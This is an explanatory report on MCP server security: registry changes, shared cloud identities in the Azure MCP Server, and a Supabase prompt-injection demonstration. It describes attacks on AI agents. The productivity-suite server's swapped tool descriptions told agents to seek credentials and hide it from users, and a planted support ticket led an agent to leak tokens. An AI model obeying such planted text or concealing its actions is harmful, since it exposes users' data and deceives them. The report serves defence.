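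Companies that run many servers tend to divide the work of managing them. At Uber, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a central gateway turns the definitions of more than 10,000 internal services into tool descriptions, but each service's owners decide which tools to expose. Snap's security team owns the system that stores credentials for outside services, which is separate from both the gateway and the servers. Agents at Snap start with read-only permissions, and an agent gets a destructive tool only if its own team and the tool's owner both agree. Cloudflare sets a risk level for each tool. Its *WriteGuard* rates adding a comment lower than triggering a production deployment, and the company plans to let server owners set these policies themselves.

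The following division would fit a company like Pinterest.

| Responsibility | Who should answer for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in tokens and service certificates | Identity team | Every server relies on them, and this team can revoke them |
| Register, proxy, deployment pipeline and logs | Platform team | All the servers share them |
| Tools, repairs and the permissions of the server's own account | Team that built the server | It knows what the tools need |
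| List of groups that may see the data | Team responsible for the data, with a security reviewer | The server's builders may not know how sensitive the data is |

The third row is the hardest to settle. The identity team can create the server's account but doesn't know which permissions it needs. The builders know, but broad permissions save them work, as they did for the administrator in the invented report server example. The builders should propose the permissions and someone outside their team should approve them, much as Snap requires two approvals for a destructive tool.

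An outside supplier, such as GitHub, maintains its server's code but does not control which token a customer gives the server. The team that adopted the server should take on the builders' responsibilities, except for repairing the code, and should install updates.

### When the owner leaves

Pinterest's register names a team and a support channel for each server, so a server doesn't lose its owner when one person resigns. It can still lose its owner in a reorganisation, and ByteByteGo doesn't describe any routine check that a listed team still exists or still accepts responsibility.

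If the server uses a departed employee's personal access token, the token will usually stop working when the company closes the account, and somebody will complain that the server is broken. A static key or a cloud identity keeps working, so the server runs normally and nobody has a reason to look at it. Errico and colleagues point out that replacing a shared token means updating every user's settings, which is impractical for a large team, so a former employee may keep a working copy for a long time.

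In an invented example, a marketing analytics team of three builds a server that can read and change a database of advertising campaigns. When the company dissolves the team, two members leave and the third moves to another department. The register still lists the old team as the owner, and the sales team's agents still call the server 200 times a day. Six months later, someone finds a serious flaw in a library the server uses. The platform team posts a warning in the support channel, but nobody reads it.

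After a week without a reply, the platform team checks the logs and finds that the sales team is the only user and only reads data. The same day, it has the server's account cut to read access, which breaks nothing and prevents an attacker from using the account to alter campaigns. Then it asks the sales team to take over the server. If the sales team agrees, it becomes the owner in the register and installs the repair. If it refuses, the platform team announces a closing date, blocks calls at the proxy, disables the account and marks the register entry as retired.

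The company could have caught this earlier by asking every owning team to confirm its servers each quarter, and by having the register flag any server whose team is no longer listed in the staff directory. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that few organisations have planned this stage even for their agents.

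## The public MCP Registry: servers that change after they are listed

Pinterest can ask the team that built a server what changed in its latest release, but a company that installs a public server usually has no contact with its authors and has to rely on what they publish. In September 2025, the Model Context Protocol project launched a preview of the official MCP Registry, an open catalogue where authors can list their servers. Developers had previously found servers through scraped GitHub pages, fixed lists and separate catalogues (Gooding, *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, 2025).

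### What the registry records and checks

The registry stores a short record of each server but none of its code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each record contains a unique name, where to get the server, instructions for running it, and details such as a description. For a local server, the record points to a package, a downloadable bundle of code, on a site such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). For a remote server, it gives a web address.

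Marketplaces and other catalogues are supposed to copy these records and add their own reviews or ratings, and AI applications are supposed to use those catalogues. The registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, so a company should list its internal servers in its own register.

Publishers must prove that they control a name before they can use it. For a name that begins with io.github.alice, the publisher signs in to GitHub as alice. For a name based on a web domain, the publisher places a key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. According to Model Context Protocol, ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's servers.

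A second check connects the package to the name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires most kinds of package to contain the server's registry name, which stops publishers from listing someone else's package as their own. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw that made the registry skip this check for container images under some conditions, so a publisher could claim someone else's image. The maintainers have fixed the flaw. For remote servers, Model Context Protocol's *Publishing Remote Servers* requires a publicly reachable address but describes no similar test of who controls it.

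These checks show who controls a name, but a company needs to know much more before installing a server. Alice can list a server for a well-known email service under io.github.alice, and only the first part of the name shows that the email company didn't write it. The registry leaves security scanning to the package sites and marketplaces. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed server's record normally stays available, marked as deleted, and each marketplace decides whether to drop it.

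Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, written in April 2026, lists four working group members and sets no date for the end of the preview.

Publishers can't edit a version once they have published it, according to Model Context Protocol, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that they can't withdraw an old version either. To change anything, they submit a new version, which the registry normally marks as the latest. A program that looks up only the server's name gets whatever the publisher released most recently.

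### How often listed servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how much these releases differ. Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote address of each version with those of the next, which made 37,160 comparisons.

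| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

In a silent change, a server's description or destination changes while its identifiers stay the same. Most of these changes are rewritten descriptions. Kraishan counts every rewrite, presumably including spelling corrections, so the 40.6% is not the share of servers that began to do something different.

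The 370 servers that moved to another host are more worrying. Kraishan doesn't claim any were malicious and expects most were routine migrations. But a change of hosting company looks the same to a client as an attacker taking over the listing. The 4.2% probably understates how often remote servers move, because only 36% of the version records include a remote address.

A client that saved the server's address at installation may keep calling the old host after the address changes. This is safer only while the publisher controls that host. If the publisher gives it up, someone else may be able to take it over and receive the calls.

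At least half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published. Many of the publishers were probably correcting a new listing, but a company that reviewed a server before the change would have approved a record that was soon outdated.

The registry can't show changes to tools, because none of its 72,606 records contains tool definitions (the names, descriptions and input schemas that a model reads). The operator of a remote server can also replace the server's code without publishing a new version. Kraishan's figures therefore leave out many of the changes that matter most to an agent.

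### Silent changes and security flaws

Kraishan also fetched source code for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the registry, and scanned it for 31 patterns that suggest security flaws. The scanner reported at least one severe finding in 11.1% of the servers. Most of these findings were in servers that accept network connections too freely, for example without authentication. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. Correcting for the error rate of each type of finding lowers the estimated share of servers with a severe flaw to about 7.6%.

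Of the scanned servers, 6,699 had several versions. Among these, servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding compared with those without one. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without, so this doesn't mean a finding was 2.96 times as likely. For example, if 10 in 100 servers without a silent change had a severe finding, the odds ratio would imply about 25 in 100 for those with one.

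This is a correlation, and Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance may cause both the changes and the flaws. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or age of the code. In a separate analysis, severe findings were more common in larger and older projects, which may also have had more releases and so more chances to change. Remote servers could also contribute to the correlation, since they have an address that can change and network code that the scanner can flag. Because Kraishan scanned only one copy of each server's code, the results can't show whether a flaw appeared before or after the change.

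A silent change is still an easy-to-check warning sign that a server deserves a closer look. It is probably a better guide than popularity, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of findings.

### Two malicious servers

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 Koi, a security company, found that an npm package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address. The package's developer had taken code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name. Fifteen versions worked as expected, and then version 1.0.16 added one line that put a hidden recipient on every message. Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms that the company had nothing to do with the package.

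Koi estimated that the package was sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that about 300 organisations were using it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before npm stopped offering the package. Both download figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

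Least privilege would not have prevented this theft, because the server needed permission to send email and stole the messages by sending email. A rule that let it contact only Postmark would probably have failed too, because the copies left through Postmark's own service. A company that had pinned its installation to version 1.0.15 would have been safe. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies already installed kept working, and a company could remove them only if it knew where they were.

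Staying on an old version doesn't help against a server that was malicious from the start. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes a server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both behaved normally for a client's first three tool calls. After that, the server sent new tool descriptions and prompts that told the agent to look for credentials on the user's machine and hide this from the user. The server needed no valuable permissions of its own, because the attack relied on the agent's other tools.

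On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes. Most would have added the malicious server to a project's MCP settings. None had been merged through GitHub's usual process when Fogel checked, and Fogel reports no stolen credentials. Someone who tested the server once or twice would have seen only harmless tools. Its public source code contained the hidden instructions, but the operator of a remote server doesn't have to run the code they publish.

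Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers, so obvious attacks of this kind seem to be very rare in the registry. However, the scanner could have missed disguised instructions, and it couldn't test what remote servers were running.

### More tools that change things

A malicious server can do more harm if people use it to change data as well as read it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of the labels they checked.

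Stein then used monthly downloads to estimate how much people used each type of tool. Action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. They were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and they leave out remote servers, which nobody needs to download. Stein also counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular server with many action tools raises the share of action tools even if agents only use it to read. Monthly downloads were still only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so the early figures rest on little data. The rise is large enough that the share of action tools probably did increase, but the 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of agents' tool calls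 change things.

Many applications let these tools run without a person's approval. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% had a step where a person must approve a tool call before it runs. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found no approval step in the default settings of 32 of 41 open-source applications and developer kits. Operators can often add one, so the real share of unapproved calls may be lower than these defaults suggest.

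### What an approval should cover

If a company approves only a server's name, it also approves whatever the publisher releases under that name later. The approval should instead record the details that could change.

| Detail | What to record | What should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Registry name, and the account or domain behind it | A different account or domain |
| Version | Exact version, and a hash of the package file | A new release |
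| Host | Full hostname of a remote server | A move to any other host |
| Tools | A fingerprint of every name, description and input schema | Any difference in the fingerprint |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. A fingerprint of the tools works the same way.

The registry checks that a publisher controls a name when they publish, but this can't reveal that someone has bought or stolen the publisher's account. A reviewer can compare a new release with the publisher's own website. For postmark-mcp, this comparison would have shown that the package was unofficial before anyone installed it, because Postmark had not published its server on npm.

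**Pinning** means fixing the exact version that a client may run, so that the client doesn't install new releases automatically. For a container image, the pin should use the image's hash, because a publisher can move a version label to a different image. Docker (2025) also ties each server it builds for its own catalogue to a specific saved state of the source code. A pinned server can still change if it downloads other software without fixed versions. Kraishan's scanner flagged this in 3% of the servers, and 93% of the flags Kraishan checked were correct.

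Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place until somebody installs an update. Kraishan's data suggests that keeping up with releases is manageable for a small number of servers. Servers with several versions averaged about four updates each in under a year, and a few publishers with hundreds of releases pushed that average up.

A customer can't pin the code on someone else's remote server, so it needs to compare the server's tools with the approved fingerprint. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) recommends doing this on every reconnection. The client should also check whenever the server sends a new list during a session, because that is when productivity-suite changed its descriptions. The comparison should include the server's prompts, since the attack used them too.

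*SchemaCaps* (2026) tested what happens when an approved tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs. For example, a tool that could open only named reports might begin to accept any file path. None of the six clients and developer kits whose behaviour was clear asked for approval again. VS Code and Claude Code, two popular coding programs, tie approval to the tool's name, so it remains valid after the change. The security scanner mcp-scan missed the change because its fingerprint covered only the tool's description.

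*SchemaCaps* proposes asking the user again only when a tool's inputs widen, which would cause fewer interruptions. But that rule would accept a change to the description alone without asking the user, and productivity-suite delivered some of its instructions that way. For agents that can reach credentials or send data out, Fogel's advice to treat any change to an approved tool's definition as a security event and require a new approval is safer.

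A fingerprint can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp. *ProbeID* (2026) tests behaviour by repeating calls and comparing the answers with those given when the tool was first approved. It found seven tools whose answers drifted over 77 days, one of them without a change in version number. In a simulated attack, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It can also raise false alarms, as when one tool's answer changed because of a change on the researchers' own machine. It might also have missed postmark-mcp, which still delivered each email and could have returned a normal answer.

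**Re-review** should start by comparing the new version with the approved one, and the company should keep using the approved version until the review is done. Tools that can change data deserve the closest check. Kraishan wants the registry to support this by recording tool definitions, showing the differences between versions, and requiring users to consent again when a remote server changes host.

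A host change also requires confirming the move and replacing any token the server holds. Suppose a company has given a remote analytics server a token for its sales data, and a new version of the listing points to a different host. The company blocks the new address until the publisher confirms the move through its official website. It then issues a new token for the new host and revokes the old one, because whoever controls the old host may still have it.

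## Azure MCP Server: one cloud identity shared by every caller

The Azure MCP Server gives AI agents tools for managing Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An employee can ask an agent to list the company's storage accounts, start a virtual machine or search the sign-in logs, and the agent calls the matching tool. Microsoft publishes the server, so customers have little reason to doubt its source. The early remote version still put them at risk, because it let everyone who could reach it use the same account.

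A developer who runs the server on a laptop usually has it use their own Azure login, so it can do what that developer can do. Microsoft intends this local version only for developers inside an organisation. A company can also run one copy on a shared machine and let everyone's agents connect to it over the network.

### The original remote design

Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) reports that the shared version originally didn't authenticate callers, so any program that could reach the server over the network could use its tools. To carry out a call, the server signed in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, with credentials stored on its own machine. Every request therefore reached Azure under the same account, whether it came from an intern, an administrator or an intruder.

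The account that the server used depended on the machine it ran on. Microsoft's *Authentication and Security for Azure MCP Server*, documentation from 2025, lists eight kinds of credential that the server could try in order until one worked. The first was a secret in the server's environment. Managed identities were on the list, but an administrator had to switch them on. Further down the list, the server could try any login that a developer had left open in Visual Studio or Azure's command-line program. An engineer who started a shared server on a machine where they were already logged in could unintentionally let colleagues act with the engineer's permissions. Someone filling in the identity field of an inventory would have to check the host, because two copies of the same server could act as different accounts.

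### Why the shared account collects permissions

A shared account needs every permission that any of its users needs. If a developer uses the server to restart test applications, a database administrator to change settings, and a finance analyst to read costs, the account must be able to do all three. The analyst can then restart applications too.

When a tool call fails for lack of permission, the quickest fix is to give the shared account another role. Removing a role is harder because it may break somebody's work, and Azure's logs don't show whose, since every request comes from the same account.

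Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026) reports 276 tools across 57 Azure services, and a company that wants most of them to work has to grant wide access. The 2025 documentation recommends least privilege, yet its sample command creates an account that can read an entire subscription (the unit in which Azure groups a customer's resources for billing and administration). The practical reason is that an agent has to find a resource before it can do anything with it.

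Token Security concludes that the shared account "is probably over-privileged". That is a reasonable inference, but the company didn't measure the permissions of any servers in use.

### Running code on the server

In March 2026, Ariel Simon, a researcher at Token Security, presented a way to run code on the machine that hosted the remote server at RSAC, a security conference. The attacker needed network access to the server but no account. The flaw was in a catch-all tool that passed requests to Azure's command-line program when no other tool fitted and let callers choose the program's options.

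Simon could then take the server's credentials, which freed an attacker from the limits of the tools. Azure's command-line program covers much of what anyone can do in Azure, so a caller could probably have done a lot of damage through the catch-all tool alone. But an attacker could use the stolen credentials from another machine and keep using them after the company had shut the server down. An attacker who controlled the server was also inside the company's network and could send false answers or planted instructions to other employees' agents.

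Token Security warns that an attacker could compromise a customer's whole Azure environment and its Entra ID directory. This would require the server's account to have enough permissions. Simon demonstrated the attack in a test. Token Security doesn't report any attack on a customer or say how many companies ran the server this way.

### A second flaw, found separately

On 10 March 2026 Microsoft disclosed another vulnerability in the same product, CVE-2026-26118, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The request could include the server's managed identity token, which the recipient could use without running any code on the server.

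Microsoft says that the attacker would gain only the permissions of that managed identity, and no wider administrator rights. This limits the damage only if the identity's permissions are narrow. If the identity could change a whole subscription, the attacker could do the same until the token expired.

Some websites merge the two findings, but the evidence suggests that they are separate:

- Microsoft credits CVE-2026-26118 to one of its own employees, Daniel Santos, and doesn't mention Token Security. Simon's report doesn't mention the CVE number.
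- Simon needed no account, while the attacker in Microsoft's description already had some low-level access.
- Microsoft repaired the forgery flaw in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. It responded to Simon by removing a tool and a way of connecting.
- Test material in Simon's report dates from August 2025, and Microsoft reserved the CVE number in February 2026.

Microsoft knew of no attacks using the forgery flaw when it published the advisory, and rated exploitation as less likely.

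### What Microsoft changed

After Simon's report, Microsoft removed the catch-all tool and the old transport, which remote clients used to exchange messages with the server. According to Token Security, a new remote version followed a few weeks later. It required callers to sign in and used on-behalf-of access, so Azure checked each request against the caller's permissions. The stable version 2.0 came out in April 2026. Its release notes, *Azure MCP Server 2.0.0*, also list protection against request forgery and prompts that ask the user to confirm sensitive or destructive operations.

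Microsoft's April announcement still offers a shared account, a managed identity, as an alternative to on-behalf-of access. In *Update authentication and authorization-related documentation*, a proposed change to the project's documentation, vukelich compares the two and warns that under a shared identity the user is "elevated" to the server's level of access. The comparison recommends the shared identity for a single team or client application, where everyone may be entitled to the same access anyway.

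Microsoft's *Deploy a self-hosted remote Azure MCP Server* explains how to connect the server to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In this setup, the server makes its tool calls with one managed identity, which by default can read the whole subscription. An administrator could easily assume that the server uses each user's own identity, because users have to sign in and the administrator has to enable a setting called "On-behalf-of login". That setting appears to cover only the connection between Copilot Studio and the server. An inventory should therefore record both how callers prove who they are and which account the server uses in Azure.

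### One attacker, three designs

Suppose a company keeps 600 resources, such as databases and virtual machines, in one Azure subscription, split into 30 resource groups (folders for related resources) of 20 each. Priya, an analyst, can read one group and change nothing. An attacker has stolen her password and got onto the company network, where a shared Azure MCP Server runs with an account that can change the entire subscription.

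Under the original design, the attacker doesn't need the password. They connect to the server and ask a tool to delete a database in a group that Priya can't see. The server sends the request from its own account. Azure carries it out because that account is allowed to delete databases, and logs the server as the caller. If the attacker then takes over the server, they can copy its credentials and change any of the 600 resources until the company revokes the credentials. Revoking them also cuts off every employee who uses the server.

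In the second design, the company adds a sign-in but keeps the shared account. A stranger can no longer call the tools, and the server can record that Priya's account made the request. But once the attacker has signed in as Priya, the server still sends the request to Azure under its own account, and Azure deletes the database.

With on-behalf-of access, the request goes through five steps.

1. The attacker signs in as Priya and receives a token meant for the tool server.
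2. The server checks that the token is genuine and meant for it.
3. The server sends the token to Entra ID, which returns a new one for Azure in Priya's name.
4. The server asks Azure to delete the database, using the new token.
5. Azure sees that Priya can't delete anything, and refuses.

The attacker can read the 20 resources in Priya's group. They could have done the same by signing in to Azure directly with the stolen password, so the tool server gives them no extra access.

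| | Original design | Sign-in with a shared account | On-behalf-of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Network access | Priya's password | Priya's password |
| Reach through the tools | Change up to 600 resources | Change up to 600 resources | Read 20 resources |
| Reach after taking over the server | Change 600 resources | Change 600 resources | Whatever its callers can reach |
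| Name in Azure's log | The server | The server | Priya |

The company must also remove the server's own rights in the subscription. If it switches to on-behalf-of access but leaves the old role in place, an attacker who takes over the server can skip the token exchange and act with the server's own rights.

### What on-behalf-of access leaves open

The second-to-last row of the table depends on who calls the server. Suppose an attacker controls the server for two days, and 11 employees use it in that time, each with read access to a different resource group. The attacker could use their tokens to read up to 220 resources. On the second afternoon, Tom, a cloud administrator who can change the whole subscription, asks his agent a question, and the agent calls the server. The attacker now has Tom's token and can change all 600 resources until the token expires.

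Callers with broad permissions are a danger even when nobody has taken over the server. If Tom's agent follows a planted instruction, its tool calls carry Tom's permissions, so Azure allows any call that Tom could make himself. Version 2.0's confirmation prompts may stop the worst of these calls if Tom's application supports them and Tom reads them. It would be safer for Tom to use an account with few rights when working with agents and a separate one for administration. The company can also switch on only the groups of tools that people need, as in Microsoft's Copilot Studio example, which enables only the storage tools.

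A job with no human caller, like the scheduled jobs that Pinterest limits to read-only work, has no user whose permissions the server can use. According to vukelich, the Azure MCP Server's on-behalf-of mode accepts only signed-in users, while its shared-identity mode also accepts applications. A company with even one nightly job might therefore be tempted to switch every caller back to the shared identity.

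It could instead run a second copy of the server for the job, with an identity that has only the permissions the job needs. A job that lists unused disks every night, for example, needs only permission to read disks. The job can sign in to that copy as an application, but signing in doesn't change what the server's identity can do in Azure.

On-behalf-of access also depends on a secure sign-in. At Microsoft's BlueHat Asia conference in 2025, Brian McNulty, then an intern, disclosed flaws in Microsoft's sample code for developers building their own MCP servers on Azure, not in the Azure MCP Server itself. Microsoft's *INTERN(al) MSRC variant hunting* explains that an employee who clicked a malicious link could unknowingly approve an attacker's program, which could then use the server as that employee. If the server had on-behalf-of access, the program would get all of the employee's permissions.

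Vukelich's comparison originally listed the risks of on-behalf-of access as "None". A reviewer objected that it is harder to set up, depends on how long users' tokens last and has limits when a request passes through several services in turn. It can also be slower. Microsoft's separate MCP server for SQL databases does not run with both on-behalf-of access and response caching, which saves answers for reuse. A shared cache could otherwise give one user's data to another.

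In return, the company gets a much more useful log. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares three ways for SQL MCP Server to sign in to a database. With a password, the database records the account in the server's settings, and with a managed identity it records the server's identity. With on-behalf-of access it records the person, and Azure's audit log has another field for the application in between. After an incident, an investigator can see whose permissions the agent used and through which server.

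The owner of a server with a shared account has to decide what all its users together may do, across services the owner may know little about. With on-behalf-of access, the people who already manage employees' rights in Azure make that decision, and the server's owner handles only the code, the sign-in and the choice of tools.

### How common shared authority is

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) measures how often MCP servers fail to tie permission to the caller, a problem it calls caller identity confusion. A user authorises a server once, and the server remembers the authorisation and then accepts calls from anyone who can reach it.

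Huang and colleagues collected the code of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program found each server's tools and traced the code from a tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. It searched that path for a check on the caller. If a check's effect was unclear from the code, the program ran the tool to see whether the call went through.

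The study reports that 2,846 servers, or 46.4% of the total, were insecure and 2,554 were secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the 5,400 servers it classified, 52.7% were insecure.

| How the server checked callers | Servers | Share of the 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Properly, on every call | 2,554 | 47% |
| Not at all | 1,279 | 24% |
| Once, then reused the result | 242 | 4% |
| During calls, but only partly or from remembered state | 1,639 | 30% |

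The shares add up to more than 100% because some servers had more than one fault. The last group is the largest of the three insecure groups and the least certain, since it includes servers whose checks "may be inconsistently applied". The evidence is firmer for the 1,279 servers with no check at all.

Even among the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 were insecure. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Others had already reported two of the eight.

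In a hand-checked sample of 100 projects, the program's detection of authorization missed 8% to 10% of cases and reported 4% to 5% wrongly. More importantly, the study examined code, not running servers. A local server can usually skip the check on callers without much harm, because only the application that launched it calls it. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker can send calls to the server over a network, but they don't measure how many of the 6,137 servers were deployed that way. Their result is best read as the share of servers that would let strangers use their authority if someone put them on a network without adding protection.

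People do put such servers on networks, sometimes by following the instructions. The security company Pluto Security found that the official server from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software, had a documented shared-token mode. Callers needed no authentication in this mode, and the server acted for them with its own token. CircleCI made authentication the default in June 2026. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* reports that a popular community-built server for GitLab, which hosts software projects, let unauthenticated callers obtain its access token in the default container setup. The server's maintainer fixed the flaw the same month.

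Huang and colleagues recommend that a server open a separate session for each connection, tie the caller's identity and token to that session, and check every tool call against it. A second caller then has to authenticate instead of inheriting the first caller's permission. They also suggest confining the server with controls outside its code, such as a container with restricted access. Confinement doesn't stop the server from confusing one caller with another, but it still works when the server's checks fail.

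## Supabase: a database key that skips the access rules

The Azure MCP Server's shared identity gave every caller the same broad rights. A developer working alone can create a similar problem by connecting one agent to a database under a role that is exempt from the database's access rules. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, which hosts databases for apps and websites.

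### Row-level security and the role that bypasses it

Supabase's databases run on Postgres, an open-source database system. Postgres has a feature called row-level security, which can limit which rows each user sees. The developer writes rules, called policies, for each table. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, a policy works like an extra condition that Postgres adds to every query.

Suppose a shop's 900 customers have sent 5,000 support messages, and a policy lets signed-in customers see only their own. If Maya has sent six messages and her browser requests every message in the table, Postgres returns only those six.

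The policies that apply to a request depend on its role, the database account it runs under. Supabase uses "anon" for visitors who haven't signed in, "authenticated" for signed-in users and "service_role" for the company's own programs. A program gets the service_role role by presenting a secret key. This role is exempt from every policy by design, because some programs, such as a nightly job that counts all the shop's messages, need to read every message. Under service_role, the same query returns all 5,000. Supabase tells developers never to use this key in a browser or expose it to customers.

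Before applying any policy, Postgres checks whether the role has a grant, which is permission to use the table at all. According to Supabase's *API keys*, even service_role gets an error without one. It rarely lacks a grant, because in older projects it automatically receives permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table. A developer could withdraw its grant on a sensitive table, but any of the company's programs that need that table would then fail.

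If a server that holds the secret key sends a signed-in user's access token with a request, Supabase applies that user's policies instead of skipping them. This limits a misled agent to what that user can access, provided the server always sends the token. An attacker who has taken over the server can leave it out.

### A support ticket that misled a developer's agent

General Analysis imagined a company that keeps its support tickets in Supabase. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes its account, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who had which role:

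- A customer wrote messages through a public form under the anon role. The policies limited that role to the customer's own ticket.
- A support worker had a role that could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables.
- A developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which reached the database through Supabase's MCP server as service_role.

An attacker posing as a customer wrote instructions for the agent in a ticket, a technique called prompt injection. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, the agent read the message and followed it. It opened a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for outside services, and copied the contents into the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens by reloading the ticket page.

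Pomerium points out that the agent violated no database permission. The policies had kept the customer and the support worker from reading the tokens, but they didn't apply to service_role, the role the agent used. The agent followed the instruction in the attacker's text, and the role it had been given determined how much it could expose.

Amazon's registry looks for the combination of private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Most attacks of this kind rely on a user connecting several MCP servers. Supabase's server provided all three by itself, so a company that looks for risky combinations should also check within each server.

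### The same agent with four different roles

Suppose the shop also stores 300 integration tokens, and an attacker who has sent six messages plants the same instructions. What the attacker can gain depends on the agent's role.

| Agent's role | What it can read | What it can write | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's role | The attacker's own 6 messages | Messages in the attacker's own ticket | Nothing new |
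| Support role | All 5,000 messages | Replies to any ticket | Other customers' messages |
| Read-only role for the whole database | All 5,000 messages and 300 tokens | Nothing in the database | Nothing through the ticket, but possibly everything through another tool |
| service_role | All 5,000 messages and 300 tokens | Any row in any table | Everything, and the power to change or delete it |

The customer's role is the safest, but it couldn't have listed everyone's tickets for the developer. The support role could have listed them and would have protected the tokens, but the agent could still have copied other customers' messages into the attacker's ticket. A new role that could only read the messages would have suited the task better than any of the four existing roles.

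The weaker roles protect data only if the developer has set up the tables correctly. If a table has no row-level security, every role with a grant can read all of it, and older projects gave the anon role those grants automatically. Views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, ignore row-level security policies by default. On 30 May 2026, Supabase stopped automatically exposing new tables in new projects, and it scheduled the same change for all projects for 30 October.

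A read-only role reliably prevents the agent from altering the database, but it protects the secrecy of the data much less well, because whatever the agent reads enters its conversation, and its other tools may be able to send it out. If the developer's agent also has a server that posts to a public issue tracker, the planted text could get the agent to post the tokens there. Even without such a tool, the developer might ask the agent to draft a reply to the customer and paste it into the ticket without noticing that it contains the tokens. Stolen tokens could also let the attacker change data at the outside services, even though the agent's own role is read-only.

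### Supabase's reply

A Supabase engineer responded in a public online discussion shortly after the demonstration. The company had already begun to recommend read-only mode in its documentation and to wrap query results in text that tells the model to ignore any instructions in the data. After these changes, the published attacks stopped working in its tests, even on weaker models. The engineer described these steps as mitigations and said prompt injection remained unsolved.

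The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. Early contact could have let Supabase warn its users before the attack became public. The complaint doesn't weaken the finding, since Supabase's own documentation now describes nearly the same attack as an example.

Supabase gave a fuller answer in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025). It listed three restrictions that the server already offered: read-only mode, limiting access to one project (each project has its own database), and choosing which groups of tools to enable. It also conceded that warnings around query results and experiments with models that screen for dangerous text had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was to keep agents away from production data (real customers' live data) and use test databases or anonymised copies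 instead.

That advice is sound, but the people who need it most will find it hardest to follow. Supabase acknowledges that many of its users build apps by instructing an AI, have no security team, and work directly on the live database because it is the only one they have.

Supabase rejected the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying the rules "remain fully enforced", but added that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. Both statements are accurate because the rules exempt service_role, so the shop's tokens in the example had no protection from the agent.

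The company also said that nobody had reported a customer data leak through its MCP server. This is weak evidence that no leak had occurred, because every query in such an attack has permission to run. The database raises no error, so a customer would have to notice unusual queries in the logs to detect the attack.

### What the settings do now

Supabase began hosting the server itself in autumn 2025. As of July 2026, its GitHub instructions recommend read-only mode and a limit to one project, but the server applies these restrictions only if the web address in the user's settings includes them. The address that users copy from Supabase's dashboard includes both options. Supabase also publishes a basic address without them, which lets the agent write to every project the user has granted it access to. One user complained that the setup screen of the connector for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant,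 offered neither option, so people who used the official connector gave Claude write access to a whole organisation.

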